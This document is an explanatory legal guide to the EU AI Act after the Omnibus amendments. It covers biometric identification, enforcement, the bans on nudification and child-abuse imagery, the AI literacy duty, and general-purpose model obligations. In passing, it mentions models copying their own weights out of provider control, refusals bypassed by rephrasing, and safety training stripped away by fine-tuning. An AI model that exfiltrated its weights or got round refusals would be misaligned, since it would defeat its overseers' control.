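- to find or identify someone suspected of a serious crime on the Act's list, which must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

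A member state must pass a law to allow any of these uses, because the Act does not itself authorise them. That law may allow only some of them. The police also need permission from a court or an independent authority for each use. In an emergency they may start without it, but they must request it within 24 hours, and must stop and delete the data if the request is refused.

The police must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. The Omnibus postponed Article 27 with the rest of the high-risk duties, but not the paragraph of Article 5 that requires the assessment. The better reading is that the police still need one, although the article that sets out its contents does not apply yet.

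This prohibition does not cover identifying people later from recordings. It also does not cover a shop scanning its customers' faces for its own purposes, although data protection law may well forbid that. Trials on the street are not automatically exempt as research. In an example from the European Commission, a municipality that tests facial recognition on volunteers during carnival has to follow the ordinary rules unless it uses a regulatory sandbox or the Act's procedure for testing in real conditions.

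### Three steps towards enforcement

The original prohibitions bound companies and public bodies from 2 February 2025. The rules on penalties for breaching them applied from 2 August 2025, and the market surveillance powers to enforce them from 2 August 2026.

Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) told businesses that fines would be enforceable from August 2025. The penalty rules did apply from then, but until August 2026 the authorities could not use the Act to demand the evidence a fine would normally depend on. The right to complain to a market surveillance authority also dates from August 2026.

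Companies may still be fined for prohibited practices they used in the year before authorities gained their new powers. Both the prohibition and the penalties were law from August 2025, and nothing in the Act seems to prevent an authority from using those powers to examine what a company did in that year. National law on time limits and penalties may restrict this. An authority cannot fine a practice that ended before the penalty rules existed.

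#### Going to court in the meantime

Private claimants did not have to wait for an authority to act. EU regulations apply directly, and the European Commission described the prohibitions as "directly applicable" in its February 2025 cover note. In *Muñoz*, a 2002 case about quality rules for fruit, the Court of Justice held that a trader must be able to enforce a regulation against a competitor in a civil court. By the same reasoning, a call centre agent should be able to ask a court to order her employer to stop using AI to infer her emotions from her voice. Such claims would be strongest where the prohibition is precise, as with emotion recognition at work, and weaker where it depends on terms such as "significant harm".

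The AI Act itself contains no right to compensation, so any damages would have depended on national law. She would also have had to prove what the software did, even though her employer and its supplier held the documents and no authority could use the Act to obtain them.

A claim under the GDPR was often easier than one under Article 5, because the GDPR lets people request their data, complain to an authority with powers of investigation, and seek compensation. As the Future of Privacy Forum points out, a practice that falls outside Article 5 may still be illegal under the GDPR, so a claimant could win without establishing whether the prohibition covered the practice.

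Article 110 of the AI Act, which has applied only since 27 July 2026, adds the Act to the laws that consumer organisations can enforce through collective claims known as representative actions. These claims could help the betting app's customers, whose individual losses may be too small to justify a lawsuit. They do not help the agent, because the procedure protects consumers, not workers.

### The two prohibitions added by the Omnibus

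The new prohibitions respond to "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into nude ones, and to general image generators that do the same on request. Early in 2026, people used Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, to generate thousands of nude images of people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The Belgian digital minister, Vanessa Matz, supported what became known as the "Grok amendment" in the talks between governments.

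Article 5(1)(ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent to this particular use. Article 5(1)(bb) covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, as defined in a 2011 EU directive, regardless of consent. The only exception is for people with a defence under national law, such as police officers who handle the material in an investigation.

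Under the recitals of the EU text, the prohibition on intimate material does not cover cartoonish depictions, nude figures who are not identifiable people, or realistic pictures that show neither intimate parts nor sexual activity. Virtual try-on tools remain legal if they expose nothing intimate or the person consents. Improving the contrast of an existing nude photograph is not manipulation, because it does not make the picture more explicit.

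#### The test for providers

A provider breaches either prohibition in two situations:

- The system's intended purpose is to generate or manipulate the prohibited material.
- The system makes such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without significant technical modification, and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse.

An app advertised as a way to undress classmates falls into the first situation. A general image generator falls into the second if users can regularly obtain nude pictures of real people by rephrasing refused requests and its provider has not taken adequate steps to prevent this. A single result that nobody can reproduce is not enough. If a third party retrains a freely downloadable image generator on pornography, the original provider can argue that this was a significant technical modification. The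 third party would be the provider of the new version if they released it.

Providers may still offer systems that make nude images of consenting adults, but under Recital 12 they are expected to build in a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. An "I have permission" checkbox would hardly meet that standard, since it records only the user's claim.

#### The test for deployers

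A deployer breaches the prohibitions only by using a system to make the prohibited material. An advertising agency that makes car advertisements with a poorly safeguarded image generator does not breach them, even if the generator once produces a nude picture by accident. A deployer who bypasses a system's strong safeguards to make prohibited material is liable, even if the system's provider did nothing wrong.

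The rules are less clear for private individuals, who are likely to be many of the users. Purely personal users are not deployers, but the European Commission's 2025 guidelines do not count criminal activity as purely personal. A teenager who makes and shares a nude picture of a classmate may therefore be covered where national law makes this a crime. If he does not share it, the answer depends even more on national criminal law. In either case, the provider of the app remains liable under the separate test for providers.

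#### What counts as "reasonable and adequate"

The Act's articles do not define "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, though a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover can depend on whether a system's safeguards meet that standard. A provider might object that it cannot know in advance how many failures would make its system illegal.

Recital 12 partly explains which safeguards are adequate. They must be reasonable for the specific system, match the state of the art, and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The provider has to consider known and foreseeable misuse, including attempts to bypass the safeguards without significant technical modification. The recital's examples include removing harmful material from training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse, and letting people report it. Corrective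 measures may depend on how the provider distributes the system. This matters for open-source releases because the provider cannot filter prompts and outputs on someone else's computer.

This tells a provider what kind of measures to take, but not how well they have to work. Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, whereas under the recital it can be enough to "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A generator that refuses 9,999 of every 10,000 abusive requests greatly reduces that likelihood, but a popular one could still produce hundreds of illegal pictures a week. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so a provider would be unwise to rely on the softer phrase alone. Safeguards that are adequate in 2026 may also be inadequate by 2028, because the state of the art changes.

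Some vagueness is probably unavoidable, because a fixed list of measures would soon be out of date and would show people what to evade. The stronger complaint is that final guidelines were not ready when the new prohibitions began to apply. The guidelines of February 2025 do not cover them, as Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, points out. Providers had only a draft of the new guidelines, which is open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The legislators had treated missing guidance as a reason to postpone the high-risk rules, but they evidently considered the harm here too urgent to wait.

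To show that a system will not produce child sexual abuse material, testers have to try to make it do so, and a successful attempt may be a crime. Recital 13 mentions such testing as a legitimate activity, but only where national law provides a defence. A provider may therefore need legal advice in each country where it tests.

### The first days of the new prohibitions

On 2 December 2026 the European Commission asked Meta, Google Search and the app stores of Apple and Google whether nudification apps were available or spreading on their services, and what they had done to prevent it. It sent these requests for information under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, rather than Article 5 of the AI Act. Such a request is not a finding that the company has broken the law. In its announcement, the Commission mentioned no investigation of an app's provider under the AI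 Act, but it linked to a complaint tool for systems that the AI Office supervises. It also confirmed that people and organisations can enforce the new prohibitions directly in court.

Action against app stores and search engines may well be quicker than pursuing each app. Many such apps presumably come from small companies, for which the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a yearly turnover of €1 million would risk a fine of at most €70,000, and it could lose more than that if the large app stores removed its app.

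A week before the prohibitions began to apply, 81 members of the European Parliament signed a letter asking the Commission to look for nudification apps itself instead of waiting for complaints, according to the Greens' press release *Nudifier-Verbot startet in 7 Tagen* (Grüne, 2026). They also asked the Commission to extend its existing Digital Services Act proceedings against Meta to advertisements for these apps, and to take legal action against member states that had not named an authority. The press release lists Austria, Belgium and Croatia as those states.

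Belgium has told the Commission which authorities it plans to use, and expects its postal and telecommunications regulator to have the central role. But parliament still has to pass the law, and The Brussels Times reported on 1 December that no date had been set for the vote. In the meantime, a Belgian whose photo has been run through an undressing app can use the AI Office's complaint tool if the app falls within the Office's remit. Otherwise, they can go to court or to the police.

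## The duty to support AI literacy

Article 4 of the AI Act obliges providers and deployers to help their staff understand the AI systems they make or use. The duty covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. According to *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a brief from the European think tank Interface, no other jurisdiction has a binding AI literacy duty across its whole economy. The Omnibus kept the Article 4 duty but weakened it.

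### The old and new wording

The Act defines *AI literacy* as the skills, knowledge and understanding that let people deploy AI systems in an informed way and become aware of AI's opportunities, risks and possible harm. The Omnibus did not change this definition. The definition mentions the people AI affects, such as job applicants, but companies only have to educate their staff and others who operate or use AI on their behalf, such as contractors.

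| | From 2 February 2025 | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What providers and deployers must do | Take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy | Take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy |
| Level that staff must reach | "Sufficient" | None. Companies need not guarantee any individual's level. |
| What the measures must take into account | Staff's knowledge, experience, education and training, the context of use, and the people on whom the company will use the system | The same |
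| Role of public bodies | Not mentioned in Article 4 | The Commission and member states must support companies' efforts |

The old duty also required effort rather than a guaranteed result, because it included the words "to their best extent". The Commission told companies in 2025 that they did not have to measure employees' knowledge. The new sentence about individuals therefore mostly confirms the earlier position.

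The removal of the word "sufficient" matters more. Under the old text, an authority could ask whether the people using a system knew enough about it and whether the company could have done more to teach them. Now it can ask only whether the company took measures and whether those measures suited the staff and the system. A company whose employees learned little from a sensible course might have breached the old Article 4 but probably complies with the new one.

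AI literacy measures must suit the staff and the system, which still rules out some token efforts. For example, a hospital would struggle to defend showing the same ten-minute video to its press office and to the nurses who use its diagnostic software.

The Commission must now also publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, in which the member states coordinate their work on the Act, must adopt recommendations with common objectives. Article 4 sets no deadline for either task.

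### From abolition to compromise

The European Commission originally wanted to remove the duty on companies. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have required only that the Commission and member states encourage companies to ensure sufficient AI literacy. The law firm William Fry compared the texts in *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025) and concluded that literacy "would no longer be a legal obligation".

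The Commission offered reassurance that deployers of high-risk systems would still have to train their staff. But the same proposal postponed the high-risk rules, including that training duty. If it had passed unchanged, the AI Act might not have required anyone to prepare staff for any AI system until December 2027.

In their joint opinion of 20 January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected to the change. They recommended in their press release that companies keep their duty, and wrote that any new public duty should "complement, not replace" it (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from Parliament's research service (Niestadt, 2026), reports that the European consumer organisation BEUC and the Standing Committee of European Doctors also opposed the change, while two telecoms associations supported it. Parliament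 wanted companies to keep a proportionate duty, according to the Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *Digital Omnibus On AI* (2026).

The final text has the structure that the data protection authorities suggested. The first paragraph of Article 4 places a duty on companies, and the second requires public bodies to support them. But DLA Piper's *Navigating Simplification Without Sacrificing Safeguards* (2026) explains that the authorities had also recommended keeping the existing obligation. That obligation included a sufficient level of AI literacy, and on this point the legislators moved closer to the Commission's position.

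### Whether the duty needed softening

In recital 8 of the Omnibus, EU legislators gave three reasons for the change. They said that strict obligations to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy did not suit every kind of provider and deployer, and that these obligations created an extra burden, particularly for smaller companies. They also said that AI literacy should be a strategic priority "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions".

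The last reason is hard to reconcile with the second. If companies would train their staff anyway, the duty costs them little beyond paperwork. Yet the Commission estimated that removing it would save businesses €222.75 million a year, more than half of its expected savings from the whole AI bill. Either the paperwork was very expensive or the Commission expected many companies to do less training.

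That estimate is also a poor guide to what the final law saves, because the legislators kept a duty on companies. The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank, criticised the savings calculation for the wider digital package as "overly simplistic" and one-sided. The Commission cited the burden on small companies, but Niestadt notes in her summary of the consultation that these companies had mostly asked for support tools, guidance and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law.

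A better argument for softening the duty is that nobody could say what level of AI literacy was "sufficient". Interface cites a 2024 review of AI literacy tests, which found that the validated ones were designed for students or the general population, and that researchers had tested few of them beyond basic validity. Companies and authorities would therefore have struggled to show whether a company's accountants, for example, knew enough. However, the Commission could have addressed this through guidance, and the new text is hardly more precise, since it does not specify how much support is enough.

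The delay of the high-risk rules strengthens the case against softening Article 4. Until those rules apply, Article 4 is the main rule in the Act that requires the supermarket chain to teach its recruiters anything about the CV sorter, such as why they should not simply trust its ranking. More companies are in this position as AI use spreads. According to Eurostat figures in Interface's brief, 20% of EU enterprises with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024.

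The new wording probably makes little practical difference to companies that already train their staff properly. It mainly helps companies that do the minimum, because authorities now have less ground for finding their efforts insufficient.

### A company with 40 employees

Suppose a furniture maker in Porto has 40 employees. Six in marketing write advertisements with a chatbot, and five in export use an AI tool to translate emails and assembly manuals. A freelance designer also uses the chatbot on the company's behalf. The company is a deployer of both tools, and its duty covers all twelve users.

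In *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers from May 2025, the European Commission discusses a nearly identical case. It says employees who use ChatGPT to write advertising or translate text should learn about its specific risks, such as hallucination, where the system makes things up. The Commission wrote this for the stricter duty, so a company that follows it should also comply with the softer one.

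The Commission advises companies to start with four steps, which the furniture maker could take in an afternoon:

- make sure people have a general understanding of AI and of what the company uses it for
- establish whether the company is a provider or a deployer
- consider the risks of each system
- choose measures that fit those risks and what the staff already know

*AI literacy*, guidance on the amended Article 4 from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, contains much the same advice and adds that companies should keep up with new developments.

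A one-hour session for the twelve users would be a reasonable measure. It could explain how the tools produce text and show examples of their errors, such as a made-up product feature and a mistranslated safety warning. The staff should also learn not to paste customers' personal data into the tools without permission, and whom to ask when they are unsure. A bad translation in an assembly manual could injure someone, so the export team might agree to have someone who reads the language check every warning before printing.

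The carpenters don't need to attend if they never use AI at work, because the Commission applies the duty to people who deal directly with an AI system. Interface suggests giving occasional users a general awareness of AI and its risks, and also teaching people who need a tool for their job about its limits and how to check its output. The export team would belong to the second group. For staff who operate or oversee high-risk systems, Interface recommends a documented competence assessment. Article 4 doesn't require this, but it would be sensible if the company later bought a CV sorter.

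The company does not need an exam, an outside certificate or an AI officer. It should keep a record of the session, and the Bundesnetzagentur recommends noting its content, length and participants. If the company replaces the chatbot or starts using it to answer customers, it should consider whether the staff need a refresher.

Emailing everyone the tools' instructions would be riskier. The European Commission warned that this might be "ineffective and insufficient" in many cases. The new text requires only measures that support literacy, but those measures must take into account what the staff already know and what they use the tools for. Even if an email counts as a measure, one that ignores these factors does not meet the requirement.

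#### Learning from other companies

The Commission also runs an online repository of more than 40 literacy programmes from companies and public bodies. An early edition, the *Living Repository of AI Literacy Practices* (2025), includes a programme from AI & Partners, a firm with 16 to 49 employees. The current collection includes one from the software company Alteryx, which offers learning resources to all staff and extra training for particular roles.

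Copying one of these programmes does not create a presumption of compliance, and the Commission does not endorse them. The examples that the Commission must publish under the new Article 4 should be more useful in a dispute, because the law describes them as examples of "how to comply". A company that followed one closely would have a good answer if an authority questioned its compliance, although the Act gives the company no formal protection.

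### Penalties

The AI Act itself sets no fine for most companies that breach the literacy duty in Article 4. Article 99(4) lists duties whose breach can lead to a fine, but does not include this one. Cabral (2025), a commentator on EU law, found no fine for it in the neighbouring paragraphs either. He concluded that authorities could not fine a company for poor literacy under the AI Act alone, although they could use their other enforcement powers. He called it "a strange scenario" for the Act to create an obligation without a fine.

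The European Commission nevertheless told companies that national authorities could impose penalties for breaches of Article 4. The two positions are compatible because the Commission meant the member states' own penalty rules, which can cover Article 4. The furniture maker's risk therefore depends on Portuguese law, and an identical company in Spain could face a different penalty or none.

Any penalty must be proportionate, and the Commission considers one more likely if poor training has led to an incident. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, an Irish regulator expected that it would treat poor AI literacy as a factor in wider cases rather than pursue it separately.

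#### Fines from the AI Office

Different rules apply to operators supervised by the AI Office, such as companies that offer AI systems built on their own models. The new Article 75c(4) appears to let the Office fine them for breaching any provision of the Act that applies to them. On that reading, the Office could fine a large AI company for failing to support its employees' AI literacy, even though Article 99(4) omits that duty. The furniture maker would remain under national supervision even if the AI Office supervised the company behind its chatbot.

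A company facing such a fine could object that the Office has the same role as a national market surveillance authority (recital 33), and so should not be able to fine a breach for which the Act sets no fine elsewhere. But according to the same recital, the Omnibus specifies and supplements the Office's powers as well as limiting them, so the Office's power to fine need not match that of national authorities. Lawyers do not seem to have published an analysis of this point yet. Cabral's conclusion does not settle it, because he wrote in February 2025, before the Commission proposed the Omnibus. The Commission's statement from May 2025 that the AI Office does not enforce Article 4 also predates the Office's new powers.

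#### Claims for damages

Even without a fine, poor AI literacy can also be expensive for a company, because an injured person can sue under national law. The Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy may count as a breach of a company's duty of care, particularly if it causes harm.

If a customer in France were injured because the furniture maker's manual mistranslated a warning, a court might well ask what the export team knew about the translation tool. The company could not rely on the new sentence in Article 4 as a complete defence, because that sentence limits only what the AI Act requires, and national law has its own standard of care. A record of the training session and of who checked the manual would be much better evidence of care.

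## Duties of general-purpose AI model providers

Articles 51 to 56 of the AI Act apply to the companies that make the models used in chatbots, translation tools and CV sorters. All providers of general-purpose AI models must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. These duties have applied since August 2025. In this part of the Act, the Omnibus changed only one paragraph, on codes of practice.

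### When a model counts as general-purpose

The Act's definition requires "significant generality" and competence at many tasks, and a company cannot easily measure either. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission says that a precise list of tasks is not feasible, and it uses a model's training compute instead. This is the number of floating-point operations, or single calculations, that went into training. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

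- Its training took more than 10^23 operations.
- It can generate language, as text or speech, or can turn text into images or video.

Developers typically need about 10^23 operations to train a model with one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on a large amount of data. The guidelines' estimates for eight models of roughly this size range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 operations. The largest model, with 3.8 billion parameters, falls below 10^23, while the smallest, with 600 million, exceeds it because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

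The Commission first proposed a threshold of 10^22 and raised it after a public consultation, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Several of its earlier examples were research models from universities and non-profits, which it came to see as unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. By July 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted at least 201 models above the higher threshold and another 126 that might be, The Stack reported.

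The threshold is only indicative. A model that can do only one task, such as transcribing speech, playing chess or forecasting the weather, is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 operations. In exceptional cases, a model below the threshold can be general-purpose if it is good at many different things. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them. The AI Office has since published answers to further questions from companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

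### Who the provider is

A laboratory that uploads its model to another company's website for download is the model's provider, not the company that runs the website. Offering the model through a programming interface, a cloud service or an app also counts as placing it on the market. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market.

A laboratory can avoid these duties by clearly excluding the distribution and use of its model in the EU. If another firm builds that model into a product for EU customers anyway, the European Commission treats the firm as the model's provider, so it has to document a model it didn't train. A start-up should therefore read a model's licence before building on it.

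#### Firms that modify a model

Many European companies adapt existing models instead of training their own. Suppose the Lyon firm downloads a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, and trains it further on CVs and job advertisements. The firm becomes the provider of the modified model only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

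Training the original model took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, by a formula explained below, so the limit is 2.1 × 10^24. To reach it, the firm would have to train the model on another five trillion tokens. Training on a more realistic 100 million tokens would use less than a thousandth of one percent of the original compute, so the firm remains the provider of an AI system only.

A firm that doesn't know the original compute and cannot estimate it uses a substitute limit. The limit is a third of 10^25 operations if the original is a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 otherwise. This can be much stricter than the normal rule. The Lyon firm would reach the substitute limit after training the same 70-billion-parameter model on only about 80 billion tokens, so it has good reason to find out how the developer trained the model.

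A firm that becomes a provider by modifying an existing model only has to document its changes and the data it used for them. But if the original was a model with systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one is too, and the firm takes on the extra duties for such models. The Commission currently expects few modifications to make a firm a provider.

Compute is an especially weak measure here because someone can remove much of the safety training from a downloadable model with further training that uses far less than a third of the original compute. In principle, the guidelines could cover such a modification, because their underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the one-third limit as the specific case in which a modifier becomes a provider, so companies will understandably treat it as a firm boundary.

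### What every provider must do

The first of Article 53's four main duties is **technical documentation**. A provider must describe the model's architecture, training, testing, data, computing resources and energy consumption, and keep the description current for as long as the model is in use. The AI Office can request it for itself or for a national authority, but the public has no right to see it.

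Providers must also give **information to downstream firms**, the companies that build AI systems on the model, without waiting for them to request it. The information covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical requirements, and the type and origin of the training data. A firm that launches a CV sorter after December 2027 will need such information for its own high-risk documentation, since it cannot otherwise know much about a model another company trained.

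The third duty is to have a **copyright policy**. EU copyright law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access, for the purpose of analysing them by computer, unless the owner has reserved that right. A newspaper can reserve it with a machine-readable notice on its website. The policy must ensure that the provider finds and respects such reservations, using state-of-the-art technology. One policy can cover all of a provider's models.

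Finally, each provider must publish a **summary of the training content**. It must follow a template that the Commission published with an explanatory notice on 24 July 2025 (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). For text and images collected from the web, large companies must name the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken. A newspaper can learn from this that a company used its website heavily, which may be enough to start a negotiation or a lawsuit. But a photographer can't learn from the summary whether the company copied a particular picture, and a small website may not be listed.

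#### The open-source exemption

Providers of free and open-source models do not have to write the technical documentation, inform downstream firms or appoint an EU representative. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data. The European Commission explains that releasing a model openly reveals little about its training data or how the developer dealt with copyright.

The exemption covers fewer models than are commonly called "open source". The provider must publish the model's weights (the values of its parameters) and information on its architecture and use. Anyone must be free to obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or if it requires very large companies to ask for separate permission, as Meta's Llama licences have done. Selling optional technical support does not count as charging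 for the model, but hosting it only on a website with paid advertising does, as does collecting users' personal data for anything except the model's security.

The guidelines are not entirely consistent on safety restrictions. In one paragraph, the Commission wants licences to allow use without restrictions, apart from terms on attribution and on sharing under similar conditions. A few paragraphs later, it accepts proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights. A developer who bans using its model to design weapons can probably rely on the later, more specific paragraph.

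The open-source exemption never covers models with systemic risk. Publishing the weights of these models makes some of their extra duties harder to meet, because the developer cannot withdraw the model from everyone who has copied it.

### Models with systemic risk

A *systemic risk* is a risk of large-scale harm arising specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives examples: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, loss of control over AI, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. A model is classified as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if training took more than 10^25 operations in total, a hundred times the threshold for general-purpose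 models.

#### Estimating the compute

For many language models, a developer can estimate the compute with a short formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, which makes six.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
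| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| 70 billion | 24 trillion | 1.01 × 10^25 | Yes, barely |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes |

A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the training time in seconds, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. By the European Commission's figures for Nvidia's H100 chip, 10,000 chips running at half their peak speed would perform 10^25 operations in a little over 23 days.

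The formula leaves out the compute used to generate training text with another model. That compute also counts if the text isn't publicly accessible, and it includes the compute for text the developer discarded. Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model in the first row used a 400-billion-parameter model to generate five trillion tokens, and included the best of them in the 15 trillion training tokens. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so this adds 4 × 10^24 operations. That brings the total to 1.03 × 10^25, which is above the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk.

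The formula gives too high a figure for models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, as many large models do, because it assumes that they use all of them. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 20 billion per token, training it on 15 trillion tokens would take only about 1.8 × 10^24 operations. Estimates need only be accurate to within 30%, so a model reported at 8 × 10^24 operations could actually be just above the threshold.

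#### Is compute the right measure?

The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capabilities from less compute, so a new model below the 10^25 threshold can be more capable than an old one above it. Budgets are also growing, so more models pass the threshold without being among the most advanced. Training compute also excludes the computation a model performs while answering a question, which can improve its answers considerably.

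Distillation is probably the most awkward case. A developer distils a model by training it to imitate a larger one, which can give the smaller model much of the larger one's ability. Under the guidelines, the developer does not have to count the compute used to train the larger model, so a distilled model may be very capable and still have a low official compute figure.

Compute also doesn't measure how many people use a model. A mediocre model in an app with 300 million users could plausibly do more damage than a better one that hardly anyone uses.

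A compute threshold has a practical advantage that is hard to replace. Developers plan their computing budgets, so they know before training starts whether they will exceed the threshold. Capability tests can only forecast results at that stage, and the answers depend on the choice of tests and how hard the testers try. Compute is a reasonable way to decide which models regulators should look at first. The Act does not use it to judge how dangerous each model is, and it would be a poor measure of that.

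The Act lets both the provider and the Commission correct a classification based on compute. A provider can argue that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models despite its compute. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission expects evidence such as test results. The Commission will not accept the argument that the provider's safeguards have made the model safe, because the extra duties exist to reduce that risk. The provider must comply with those duties while the Commission decides.

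The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the model's market reach. Starting six months after the designation, the provider can ask the Commission to reconsider, but only for new reasons.

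The Commission can also change the threshold or add other indicators through a delegated act, a legal instrument for updating details of a law. In its view, the level of ability that defines "the most advanced models" can change over time, so a model at the frontier in 2024 might have a good case for leaving the class a few years later, even if the threshold stays the same.

#### Notifying the Commission

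A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the training compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Because developers can usually estimate total compute from their plans, the Commission expects them to do so before the main training run and to notify it then if the estimate reaches the threshold. The notification must include the estimate, to two significant figures, and the method used to calculate it. A provider whose first estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute in case later training takes the model over it.

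If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model and may fine the provider. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, so failing to notify does not delay them.

#### The four additional duties

Article 55 adds four duties to those in Article 53:

- **Evaluation.** The provider must test the model with standardised methods and state-of-the-art tools. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harmful things.
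- **Risk assessment and mitigation.** The provider must look for systemic risks at EU level, trace their sources and reduce them. If tests show that a model gives useful help with making a pathogen, for example, the provider has to do something about it.
- **Serious incidents.** The provider must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible corrective measures. Where appropriate, it must also report them to national authorities.
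- **Cybersecurity.** The provider must protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. A thief who obtains the weights can run the model without the provider's safeguards.

Serious incidents involving models include the same kinds of harm as those involving high-risk systems, such as deaths, whether the model leads to them directly or indirectly. The European Commission also includes serious cybersecurity breaches, such as theft of a model's weights or a model copying its own weights out of the provider's control. Indirect harm may be hard for providers to track because they often cannot see what happens in other companies' products. If a medical chatbot gives fatal advice, the chatbot's maker will probably know before the provider of the underlying model does.

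The duties last for the model's whole lifecycle, which begins with the main training run. A provider therefore has to keep reassessing the risks, including after release, as it changes the model and as people find new uses for it.

How demanding these duties are depends largely on how well models can be tested. In July 2025, the Commission acknowledged that outside evaluators were still developing their methods, which might be inconsistent at first, and promised to take this into account in enforcement. That is fair to the companies, but two providers could both claim state-of-the-art testing after running very different tests.

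### The Code of Practice

The Act does not specify, for example, how many tests are enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary document by independent experts, fills in much of this detail. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes three chapters:

- **Transparency** contains a form on which any provider can record the information that Article 53 requires.
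- **Copyright** turns the duty to have a copyright policy into practical measures, such as respecting the robots.txt files with which websites tell automated crawlers what they may collect.
- **Safety and Security** is for providers of models with systemic risk. It requires a written framework for managing these risks and a report on each model.

#### Who has signed

In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as smaller firms such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias. xAI, the maker of Grok, has signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must prove in some other way that it complies with the transparency and copyright rules.

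Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties and that its measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). If he is right about the Code's scope, that is a good reason not to join a voluntary agreement, but Meta still has the same duties under Articles 53 and 55 as other providers. The European Commission reports that Meta did sign the separate code on marking AI-generated content. The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are also absent from the September list of signatories to the Code that Meta refused.

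The number of signatories has fallen since the start. Euronews reported in August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign (Kroet, 2025). Accexible was still on a European Commission list from April 2026 but was no longer listed by September. The large companies Kroet mentioned, such as Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, are all still signatories.

The number of signatories does not show how many frontier developers have signed, because providers without a systemic-risk model may also sign the safety chapter, and some of the small firms on the list presumably have no such model. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office says that most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed the Code and are implementing it, which is more informative than the total.

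#### What a signature proves

A company that signs the Code promises to follow it, and the AI Office monitors whether it does. A company can demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55 by following the Code, because the Commission and the European Artificial Intelligence Board have judged the Code adequate for that purpose. The Commission then focuses on checking that the company follows the Code, and may reduce a fine in view of the commitments the company has implemented.

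Following the Code does not create a legal presumption of compliance, whereas following harmonised standards would. The Code is meant to serve until those standards exist. The AI Office, or ultimately a court, could find that a signatory had breached the Act despite following the Code. This seems unlikely while the Commission considers the Code adequate, since it would mean penalising a company for following the Commission's own guidance.

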